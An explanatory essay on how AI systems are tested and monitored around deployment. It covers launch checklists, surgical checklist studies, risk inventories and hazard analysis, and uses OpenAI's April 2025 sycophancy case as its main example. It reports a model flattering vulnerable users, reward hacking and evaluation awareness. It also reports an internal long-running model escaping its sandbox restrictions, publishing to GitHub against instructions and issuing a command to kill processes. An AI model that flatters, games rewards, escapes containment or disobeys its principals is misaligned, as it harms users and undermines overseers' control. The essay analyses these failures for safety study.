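# What safety processes can and cannot catch when AI systems are deployed

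## How an AI system is checked before and after release

Deployment means putting an AI system into real use, whether by the public, paying customers or a company's own staff. Before deployment, the people responsible usually test the system, search for harmful behaviour by hand and decide whether the results are good enough. Afterwards they monitor it, and repair or withdraw it when something goes wrong. They rely heavily on these checks because modern AI models are produced by training on huge amounts of data, and nobody can yet reliably predict a model's behaviour from its inner workings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, whereas systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical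 reliability threshold.

### From finished model to product

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes the checks that OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, runs on a model before it becomes a product. OpenAI published it on 2 May 2025, days after withdrawing an update that had made its GPT-4o model too eager to please. It is one company's account of its own practice at that date. It lists the kinds of check without giving a strict order, so some may well run at the same time.

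OpenAI starts by testing a candidate, a version of the model that has finished training. Staff run offline evaluations on it, which are fixed sets of questions and tasks with no live user involved. These cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. In-house experts also spend a good deal of time talking to each candidate. OpenAI informally calls these conversations "vibe checks" and uses them to look for problems that automated tests and user trials might miss.

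Some safety evaluations are blocking, meaning that a bad result stops the release. In May 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. The company also checked how its models answered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It used its tests for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. For models at the edge of current capability, OpenAI also assessed whether the model could contribute to severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It also used red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company tried to make the model misbehave, to test its resistance to known harms and find new ones.

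A candidate that gets this far goes to a small number of real users in an A/B test, which gives some people the new version and others the old one. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. After full release, staff monitor what users do and report. If they see a problem, they can quickly change the instructions the model receives with every conversation, or restore the previous version, which takes longer. Incident response is the organised process of noticing, containing, explaining and correcting failures at this stage.

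OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety process that begins during research, while the model is still in training, and continues through internal and then external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to each next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. During internal deployment, staff use the model in their ordinary work, and it can already reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

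The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development, and that progress in capabilities has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a leading model. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The 2025 sequence starts from a finished candidate, so it has no step that covers the training period.

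### Developers and deployers

The developer that trains a model is often not the organisation that offers it to users. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* defines deployers as organisations that serve models or AI-based applications to end users. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT, while a bank that builds a customer assistant on a rented model is only a deployer.

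The developer knows how training went and what the internal tests found, but much of that stays private. The developer doesn't know the bank's customers, its data or the tools the bank has connected to the assistant. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many serious harms appear only after someone has built the model into an application and is running it at scale. A model can therefore pass all its developer's tests and still fail at the bank, in a setting that none of the tests resembled.

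Deployers have their own release sequences, usually smaller. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends one even for a minor change to the written instructions an application gives its model. The team reruns its offline tests and compares the results with the previous version's. It then sends only 5–10% of traffic to the new version and watches error rates, response times and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. If these get worse, it rolls the change back at once. The paper's experiments support this caution, since sensible-looking additions to the instructions improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

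*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds a stage called shadow mode for agents, which are systems that write text and also take actions with software tools. The agent receives real inputs, but the surrounding software blocks any action that would change the outside world, so staff can read what the agent would have done. Shadow mode is good at showing an agent's first actions but probably weaker on long tasks, because the blocked actions have no effect and the agent's situation soon differs from the one it would have created.

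### Hazard, risk and the words for failure

A coding agent, which writes and runs software on someone's computer with little supervision, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as the agent's permission to delete files. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. If the agent wrongly deletes a folder once in 10,000 jobs and each mistake destroys a day of someone's work, a firm that runs 50,000 jobs a month should expect to lose about five working days a month.

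Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, which someone accepts by releasing the system. If the agent has to ask before deleting and the firm keeps backups, the residual risk is that a hurried user will click "yes" to deleting a folder that isn't backed up. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds the acceptable level unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk. When the company accepts the risk, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

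A foreseeable failure is one that someone could have predicted before release from what was known at the time, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder. Developers don't always foresee or test for such failures. GPT-4o's eagerness to please was foreseeable, since OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

A survived failure is one that people noticed while they could still correct it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. During limited use inside the company, a model built to work alone for very long periods got around restrictions on its access to the outside world. The existing tests had not captured this or the model's other unwanted behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored limited use.

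A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. When OpenAI later tested its new safeguards on that model, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI classed the episode as low-severity, which seems fair for a research machine, but it would have been a near miss on a server that a hospital depended on.

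### Four conditions for catching a failure

Four things have to happen for any of these processes to catch a failure. Listing them helps locate where a failure got through, but the list is not an established theory.

1. **Someone named the failure, or sampled a situation that contains it.** A named failure can have a test written for it. Sampling needs no name: testers collect a large number of realistic situations and look at what the model does in them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut real ChatGPT conversations off at a user's message and had a candidate model write the next reply. A behaviour that is rare enough will still be missing from the sample.

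2. **The test brought the failure out.** Models sometimes recognise that they are taking a test and behave differently, a tendency known as evaluation awareness. Duller mismatches matter as well. The replayed conversations predicted one known misbehaviour at about a twentieth of the rate that later appeared in real use, apparently because the replay did not reproduce the live product closely enough.

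3. **A person or an automated grader recognised it as a failure.** OpenAI's long-running model sometimes took a series of steps that each looked acceptable alone and that together led somewhere nobody would have approved. A reviewer who judged one action at a time could have read the whole record and flagged nothing.

4. **Someone with authority acted in time.** A test for deception whose results only feed a progress chart can work perfectly and stop nothing. For the most severe risks, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has an internal group of safety leaders review the safeguards and make recommendations, and company leadership takes the final decision. Speed counts too. When the long-running model posted its work on a public code-sharing site against instructions, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it and put its ideas to use.

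A failure gets through if any one of the four conditions is missing, so moderate weaknesses add up. If each condition holds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it hold, the process catches about 66 failures in 100 (0.9⁴). A second process of the same quality would raise that to about 88, provided its misses are independent of the first's. Defence in depth, the engineering practice of stacking several safeguards, depends mostly on this independence. Two teams working from the same list of known dangers will both miss whatever is absent from the list, so the second team adds much less than this calculation suggests.

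### Four kinds of failure

Two distinctions say a good deal about which processes can help: whether anyone foresaw the failure, and whether people can recover from it.

| | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen** | A bank changes its assistant's instructions, and the answers lose the format that other software needs | A model gives a novice the help needed to carry out a biological attack |
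| **Unforeseen** | A new model turns out to have learned a trick that earned reward in training without doing the job | An agent running a company's systems destroys its records and backups by a route nobody had considered |

The two examples on the right are hypothetical, but the one at the lower left happened. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed a new form of reward hacking (the general term for such tricks), which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". They found that their replay method would have exposed it before release, but they ran that analysis afterwards. A failure can also move from one row to another. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI knew about calculator hacking and had a measurement for it. Knowing about it met the first condition but not the second, and this was the misbehaviour whose rate the replay underestimated so badly.

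A failure that the company can recover from can still be permanent for the user. Restoring an earlier model repairs the product but doesn't help a person who has already acted on bad medical advice. For the same reason, a fault that staff notice in a trial with a few hundred people may be a nuisance, but the same fault may be irreparable after millions of people have used the system for a month.

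Companies built most of the sequence for three of the four kinds of failure. Offline tests, small trials and rollback suit foreseen failures that people can undo. Blocking evaluations and capability thresholds are meant for foreseen harm that nobody could undo. OpenAI's framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows such a threshold in use. In September 2026 the company concluded that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, which triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. For unforeseen failures, companies rely mainly on staff use, limited release and monitoring, which all depend on the first occurrence being mild enough to learn from.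 OpenAI made much the same distinction in 2025, relying on extensive testing before launch for the severe risks it knew about and on real-world use to reveal the "more subtle or emerging issues".

The lower right of the table covers failures that nobody can write a test for in advance and where a repair after the first occurrence comes too late. Some general precautions can still limit the damage, because they don't depend on knowing what the failure will be. Developers can give a system few permissions, release it to few people, keep a way to stop it, and assume that a model has crossed a danger threshold when tests cannot rule it out. How well these precautions work depends on what the system can get past. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they met the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, but the long-running model kept trying and found a way out in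 about an hour.

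## Checklists and launch reviews

A safety checklist is a short list of steps or questions that people go through at a fixed point in their work, usually just before they do something hard to undo. In a launch review, staff go through such a list, and someone then decides whether to release the product. Researchers have studied checklists much more closely in hospitals than in AI companies, so the best evidence on what they achieve comes from surgery.

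### How a checklist works

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Most of the items guard against staff forgetting a step they know, as happens on busy days. Staff first confirm the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. Later they confirm that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour and that the needle and sponge counts are correct.

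The checklist also forces a pause, in which everyone in the room introduces themselves by name and role. The surgeon explains what could go wrong and how much blood the patient might lose, and the anaesthetist and nurses go over their own concerns. This gives junior staff the standing to speak up, because a surgeon who has just asked for concerns can hardly object when a nurse raises one. Lucian Leape, a former surgeon who helped found the field of patient safety, argued in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) that the real point is to make everyone feel personally responsible for safety.

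Software companies have borrowed the idea. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a launch checklist that pairs questions with actions. For example, if a team's service stores data, the team has to set up backups. Specialist engineers from outside the product team go through the list and sign off on the launches they consider safe. Google rewards these engineers for putting reliability first, so they have less reason to hurry than the people who built the product.

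### Two surgical studies

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced the WHO checklist. The hospitals ranged from a large teaching hospital in Toronto to a rural one in Tanzania. A trained data collector at each site followed patients until they went home or 30 days had passed, covering 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients who received all six basic safety steps tracked in the study rose from 34.2% to 56.7%.

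The cause of the improvement is unclear. At one hospital, the share of patients for whom staff carried out all six steps barely changed (94.1% before, 94.2% after), yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have caused this, but the researchers could not measure how well staff carried them out. Something unrelated may also have changed, since the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. People also tend to work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the presence of an observer in the operating room did not explain the result, but staff knew about the study even when no observer was there.

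Ontario then provided a much larger test when its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not a statistically significant change. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

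The Ontario result doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the checklist. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.80 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. A halving of deaths, as in the eight hospitals, is well outside that range. In *When checklists work and when they don’t*, the surgeon Atul Gawande, whose team helped develop the WHO checklist, argues that the Ontario study was too small to detect a modest effect, partly because about a fifth of the operations were eye surgery, which almost nobody dies from. He cites a programme in American veterans' hospitals that combined the checklist with a day of team training and reduced deaths by 18%, an effect that would fit within Ontario's range.

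### Adoption on paper

After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. Gawande thinks many teams weren't really using it. When a British mandate led to similarly high reported use, he writes, observers found that staff followed the critical elements in 9% of cases.

Interviews with Canadian staff support this. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, 17 of them in Ontario, for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*. Most said that teams went through the checklist incompletely or inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. An Ontario surgeon said that nurses tend to mark it complete because otherwise a manager will ask why the operation went ahead.

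Video gives a more direct measure of checklist use. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating room with the patients' records. According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed 47%. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have silently checked some of the others. Silent checks can still catch a forgotten step, but they don't give anyone else in the room a chance to object.

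A competing explanation is that the checklist never worked as well as the first study suggested. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, complained that critics blamed poor implementation and hardly considered this possibility. They noted that the reported benefit was larger than the combined benefit of the individual steps, and that North American hospitals had required several of those steps for years. Haynes and colleagues' figures give this explanation some support. In their four hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant.

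Both explanations are probably partly right. The early study had a weak design and an implausibly large effect, and Ontario's compliance figures are hard to believe. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals reported a special intervention or educational programme, but nobody required formal team training. Urbach and colleagues found that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies with large effects had either trained teams extensively or used a much broader set of checks. Requiring staff to fill in a checklist therefore seems to achieve little by itself. A checklist that a trained team actually uses probably does some good, though perhaps much less than halving deaths.

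### Launch reviews at AI companies

Many items in an AI launch review are evaluations, and the effect of a bad result depends on whether the evaluation is blocking or only recorded. Suppose a company finds that its new model makes false statements in 6% of answers, compared with 4% for the old one. If the evaluation is blocking and the limit is 5%, the release stops, and anyone who wants to go ahead has to argue for an exception. If the company only records the result, the release goes ahead unless someone objects, and that person has to persuade colleagues who already have a launch date.

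Companies have good reasons to record some test results without letting them block a launch. A new test may be noisy or measure the wrong thing, and if it keeps stopping good models, staff will soon look for ways around it. But a recorded test only protects users if someone reads the result and has the authority to act on it. In spring 2025, OpenAI was still mostly recording its hallucination and deception results without blocking launches on them.

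Recent research suggests that many AI teams find it easier to adopt small precautions than checks that can stop a product. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, about 80% of those surveyed said they had adopted at least one responsible-AI practice, but only 42.6% had taken training in the subject and 30.0% tested for bias or fairness. In interviews, managers described small precautions such as gut checks of a model's output and keeping private data away from outside models. These were less risky for them because they didn't slow development or need approval from senior managers. A launch review with the power to block a release usually slows development and needs senior approval, so individual managers are unlikely to set one up on their own.

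*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published over six years. The barriers it describes include limited training, uneven support from the organisation and a lack of methods that fit daily work. The Canadian surgical staff had much the same complaints. Most of this research describes how people work, often in their own words, and doesn't measure how many failures reach users. The surgical studies did try to measure outcomes, by counting deaths and complications. The Ontario results are a reason for some caution about a survey in which 80% of managers report good practice.

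### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI's launch review let through an update to GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning it tended to please users even when that was dishonest or against their interests. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a detailed account a week after the release, and journalists later interviewed many of the people involved.

To make an update, OpenAI's staff tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

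Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores an honest reply three points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply two points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the honest reply one point ahead, but adding both puts the flattering reply one point ahead, so training starts to favour flattery.

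OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, the company then narrowed many candidate versions down to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tried these on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back every day, a measure that had become important to the product team.

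None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk and had included an instruction against it in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work had not become part of the release process. Testing for sycophancy was possible, because OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

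Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the failure quite precisely before the release.

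OpenAI then had to weigh good test results against the testers' subjective doubts. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.

Users soon complained that ChatGPT's flattery was absurd, and some of its answers were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

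The previous version also had problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a late March update called GG, one of the recent updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August, the company replaced it as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating.

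OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce known limitations even for small updates. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published the technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. It was also still unclear who had approved the release.

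### Where the failure got through

The April update got past three checks. Each failed at a different one of the four conditions for catching a problem: naming or sampling it, making it appear, recognising it, and acting in time.

The offline evaluations did not include a release test for sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the problem and named it in the Model Spec. Good scores on the existing tests therefore gave little information about how sycophantic the model was.

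The user trial came closer to catching the problem, because it covered real conversations and the model very probably flattered people in many of them. But OpenAI was judging the model by what users liked, and many users like flattery, so it could easily miss that the flattery was a fault. OpenAI had also just added users' ratings to the training rewards, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well in a test of approval. The trial was therefore a much weaker independent check than it must have seemed.

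The expert testers noticed that something was wrong, whether or not they could name it precisely, and their warning reached the people making the decision, who did not act on it. The testers had no power to stop the release, and there was no rule about how much their concern should count against a favourable trial. A surgical team has much the same problem when the nurse speaks up and the surgeon carries on.

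### What a checklist cannot do

The most obvious limit of a checklist is that it covers only what someone thought to include. Google met this problem when it launched Android. Its existing checklist was written for services that engineers could repair within hours or days by changing software on the company's own machines, but they couldn't repair millions of phones that way. The launch engineers had to consult specialists in mobile software to work out which old questions still applied and which new ones they needed. Reviewers can use a structured inventory of risks to add items before anything goes wrong, but the inventory also depends on what people think to include.

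Approving changes separately also misses interactions between them. Ten changes that are each harmless alone form 45 pairs and more than a thousand possible combinations, too many for a team to test one by one. It is more practical to test only the finished combination, but this works only if some test measures the property that the combination has made worse. OpenAI tested the finished combination in April 2025, but none of its tests measured that property.

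A checklist also can't determine how serious a concern is when nobody has quantified it. It can include the question "Do the expert testers have concerns?", but if the answer is "slightly", someone still has to decide whether that justifies a delay. OpenAI's new rule is an improvement because it allows such a concern to stop a launch, but it doesn't settle how many testers have to be uneasy, or how uneasy. Experienced testers may well find something slightly wrong with almost every new model, and a company that stopped each time would release very little. A record of testers' doubts and what happened after each release would show how often the doubts were justified. It couldn't settle how much delay a given chance of harm justifies, because that is partly a question of values.

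A checklist can improve over time if reviewers add an item after every miss. Google does roughly this by requiring staff to justify each question on its launch checklist, ideally with a past launch disaster. OpenAI did the same when it added tests for sycophancy, which should make an exact repeat of its April 2025 sycophancy failure much less likely.

The list keeps growing, though, and Google found that engineers tend to sidestep a process they consider too burdensome, especially when they are short of time. To limit this growth, Google at one point required a vice-president's approval for every new question, and it still reviews the whole list once or twice a year to remove obsolete ones. The surgical studies suggest what happens when staff have to complete a list they no longer believe in.

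A new checklist item also tends to describe the failure as it last appeared. The April model's flattery was so crude that users were mocking it within days. Georgetown Law reports that experts warn models may learn more skilful flattery, which would be harder to detect. A test built from the April examples could miss it.

And an item added after a miss comes too late when the first failure is one that nobody can undo.

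## Risk inventories and hazard analysis

A risk inventory is a structured list of the ways a system could cause harm. Organisations use it to decide what to test and guard against. With a good inventory, reviewers can add an item to a launch checklist before the first failure.

### What goes into an entry

Ziosi and colleagues describe risk identification as a search for sources of risk, possible events, existing controls and consequences. Each entry in an organisation's risk inventory also needs an owner, a person who has to act on it.

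Suppose a firm gives its sales staff an office agent that reads their mail, finds documents and sends email. One source of risk is that the agent can both read messages from outsiders and send them files. A possible event is that a customer asks for the firm's discount list and the agent sends it. The consequence is that the customer learns what other customers pay. As controls, the firm's mail server blocks attachments marked confidential, and the user has to approve each outgoing message. The risk's owner is the head of sales, who can have the agent's permission to send email removed.

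Splitting the entry like this makes it easier to act on. Testers can stage the event by sending the agent such a request. They can also test each control, for example by checking whether the mail server still blocks the discounts if the agent pastes them into the message instead of attaching the file. Red teams often use the inventory's categories to divide up their work. Someone also has to estimate how likely and how severe the event is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

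If the listed owner of a risk in the inventory is a junior analyst who can't change the agent's permissions, the owner lacks the authority to act on it. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, therefore match each step in adopting an AI system with the teams most likely to carry it out. Their research centre had earlier condensed 7,741 recommendations from 52 guidance documents into 258, which is still a lot for one firm to assign.

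### Three published lists

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a general catalogue of AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built it by searching for documents that classify AI risks and extracting their categories (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). It now has 1,725 entries from 74 documents, up from about 770 in August 2024. The current version, its fourth, came out on 4 December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025).

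The repository sorts risks by cause and by type of harm. The causal scheme records whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The types of harm fall into seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains that range from privacy leaks to weapons development. On average, the source documents cover only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 7% of the documents mention risks from interactions between AI agents. A firm that copies its inventory from a single published framework will therefore probably start with large gaps, though some of the missing subdomains may not matter to it.

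Many of the 1,725 entries repeat the same dangers, because the source documents overlap heavily. Slattery and colleagues also did not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) had already criticised catalogues of this kind for not showing how a harm applies to a particular system, how probable it is or how anyone would find it. These gaps are a good reason not to treat a catalogue as a finished inventory, but it can still remind people of risks they would have forgotten. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews.

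The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a shorter list in July 2024 in its profile for generative AI, which applies NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile lists 12 risks, including confident false statements, breaches of privacy and faults in components from other suppliers. It also suggests more than 200 actions and labels each with the risks it addresses, which brings a firm closer to choosing controls. Following the profile is voluntary. NIST wrote it before agents were in wide use, so the firm with the email agent would have to work out how headings such as privacy and information security apply to unwanted messages.

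The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI carries more legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for developers of the most advanced models, a group that the chairs who led the drafting expected to number about 5 to 15 companies. These developers have to identify systemic risks, which are large-scale harms linked to the most powerful models. The Code sets out a process:

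1. The developer compiles a list of possible risks, starting from the broad types in the Code and taking account of incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones its model really poses.
3. It adds four risks that the Code specifies for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
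4. It writes scenarios for each risk on the resulting list, then tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm.

The tests must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour, so the Code does not rely entirely on the developer's list. The Code also requires developers to divide responsibility for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The executive who manages a risk should therefore not be the only person telling the board that the process works.

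The European AI Office, which supervises these duties, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is too early to tell whether enforcement will improve developers' inventories or just make them longer.

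### Going part by part

A firm still has to find the risks of its own system, and engineers have systematic methods for this. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list a system's parts, ask how each could fail and trace the effects. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

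The email agent has an address book, a document search, a language model that writes the messages, an approval screen and a tool that sends them. Suppose the address book sometimes returns the wrong Anna. The analysts might score this 7 for severity, 4 for frequency and 6 for difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get 168. If the sending tool sometimes sends the same message twice, they might score that 2, 3 and 2, which gives 12. The firm would fix the address book first, perhaps by making the agent show the recipient's full address and employer.

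FMEA is good at finding ordinary faults, and an office agent will have many of them. But multiplying the scores can mislead. A catastrophe that is very rare and fairly easy to detect might score 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 2 for detection, for a product of 20, while a moderate nuisance that scores 4 on every scale gets 64. Analysts therefore often treat the most severe failures separately, whatever their product.

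Khlaaf raises the more basic objection that engineers developed FMEA for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures come from the design, so they tend to recur in the same circumstances. Harm can also arise from how parts interact, which an analysis of one part at a time tends to miss. A careful analyst could still list "follows the wrong person's instruction" as a failure of the language model. But that failure has no measured rate, and whether the model has failed in this way depends on who sent the message and what the user said earlier.

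### Looking for unsafe actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues, starts from the losses that people want to avoid. For the email agent, one loss is that confidential information reaches an outsider. Analysts then draw the system as controllers and the things they control. The user instructs the agent, the agent commands the mail system, and both the user and the agent receive information about what happened.

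For each command, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe. STPA lists four possibilities, shown here for the command to send an email.

| Way the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it when it should | It leaves a product recall notice in the drafts folder |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | It sends the discount list to a customer who asked for it |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It sends a job offer before the manager has approved the salary |
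| The agent stops too soon or carries on too long | It stops halfway through a mailing, so half the staff miss a safety instruction |

The last step is to ask why each unsafe action might happen. In the discount list example, the user tells the agent on Monday morning to answer customers' questions and to keep discounts inside the company. That afternoon, a customer asks for the list "so that we can complete the order". The agent is supposed to help complete orders, so it treats the request as part of its job. The document search finds the right file, the address book returns the right address and the approval screen appears as designed. The user, who has already approved 40 messages that day, clicks "yes".

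The agent has given the customer's request too much authority, and the approval screen relies on a tired person paying attention, but no part has broken. STPA leads the analysts to require that the system stop the agent from sending discounts outside the company unless the user has named both the document and the recipient. They can then look for a control that works even if the agent or the user makes a mistake, such as a block in the mail server.

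Working through the four possibilities takes time, and analysts still have to think of the circumstances that make an action unsafe. The method also produces scenarios without probabilities, so it doesn't show which ones deserve the most testing. Ziosi and colleagues note that hazard analysis has been used comparatively little on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). There is not yet a record of results, so the case for using STPA on AI agents rests largely on how well it fits the problem.

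### An instruction that the model did not follow

Listing a risk in an inventory can make people feel that they have dealt with it when they have only named it, as OpenAI had with sycophancy in its Model Spec. The same problem arose with another part of the Model Spec when the company's long-running internal model published work outside the company.

OpenAI reported the case on 20 July 2026. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it had found a significant improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit results through the public code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, got past the restrictions on outside access, and published its work.

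The direct harm was small, and other contestants benefited. Six successive record-breaking entries cited the model's submission, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The same behaviour would have been much more serious if the work had contained customers' data or details of a security flaw.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. But forgetting is probably only part of the explanation. A model that had forgotten the instruction about Slack would still have run into the restrictions on outside access, and this one worked for an hour to get past them.

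### Counting the tests

The Model Spec already had rules for such a situation. Its chain of command determines whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict, and it tells models to check with the user when unsure about an action that is costly or hard to undo. Yoav Hollander pointed out in a post on the Foretellix CTO Blog (2026) that the model had broken both rules and that OpenAI's public report of the incident never mentioned the Model Spec. In safety engineering, he writes, it is a classic warning sign when a requirement existed, the tests missed a violation of it, and the published explanation doesn't mention it.

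OpenAI has published a set of tests for the Model Spec, with markers that link individual clauses to tests. Hollander counted 47 test prompts for the general clause on the chain of command and none for a more specific clause, which Hollander thinks decided the case. That clause says that users may sometimes "implicitly delegate authority to tool outputs", which here would include the contest's instructions. The four clauses on controlling and communicating side effects and the two on confirming before an irreversible action also had no test prompts.

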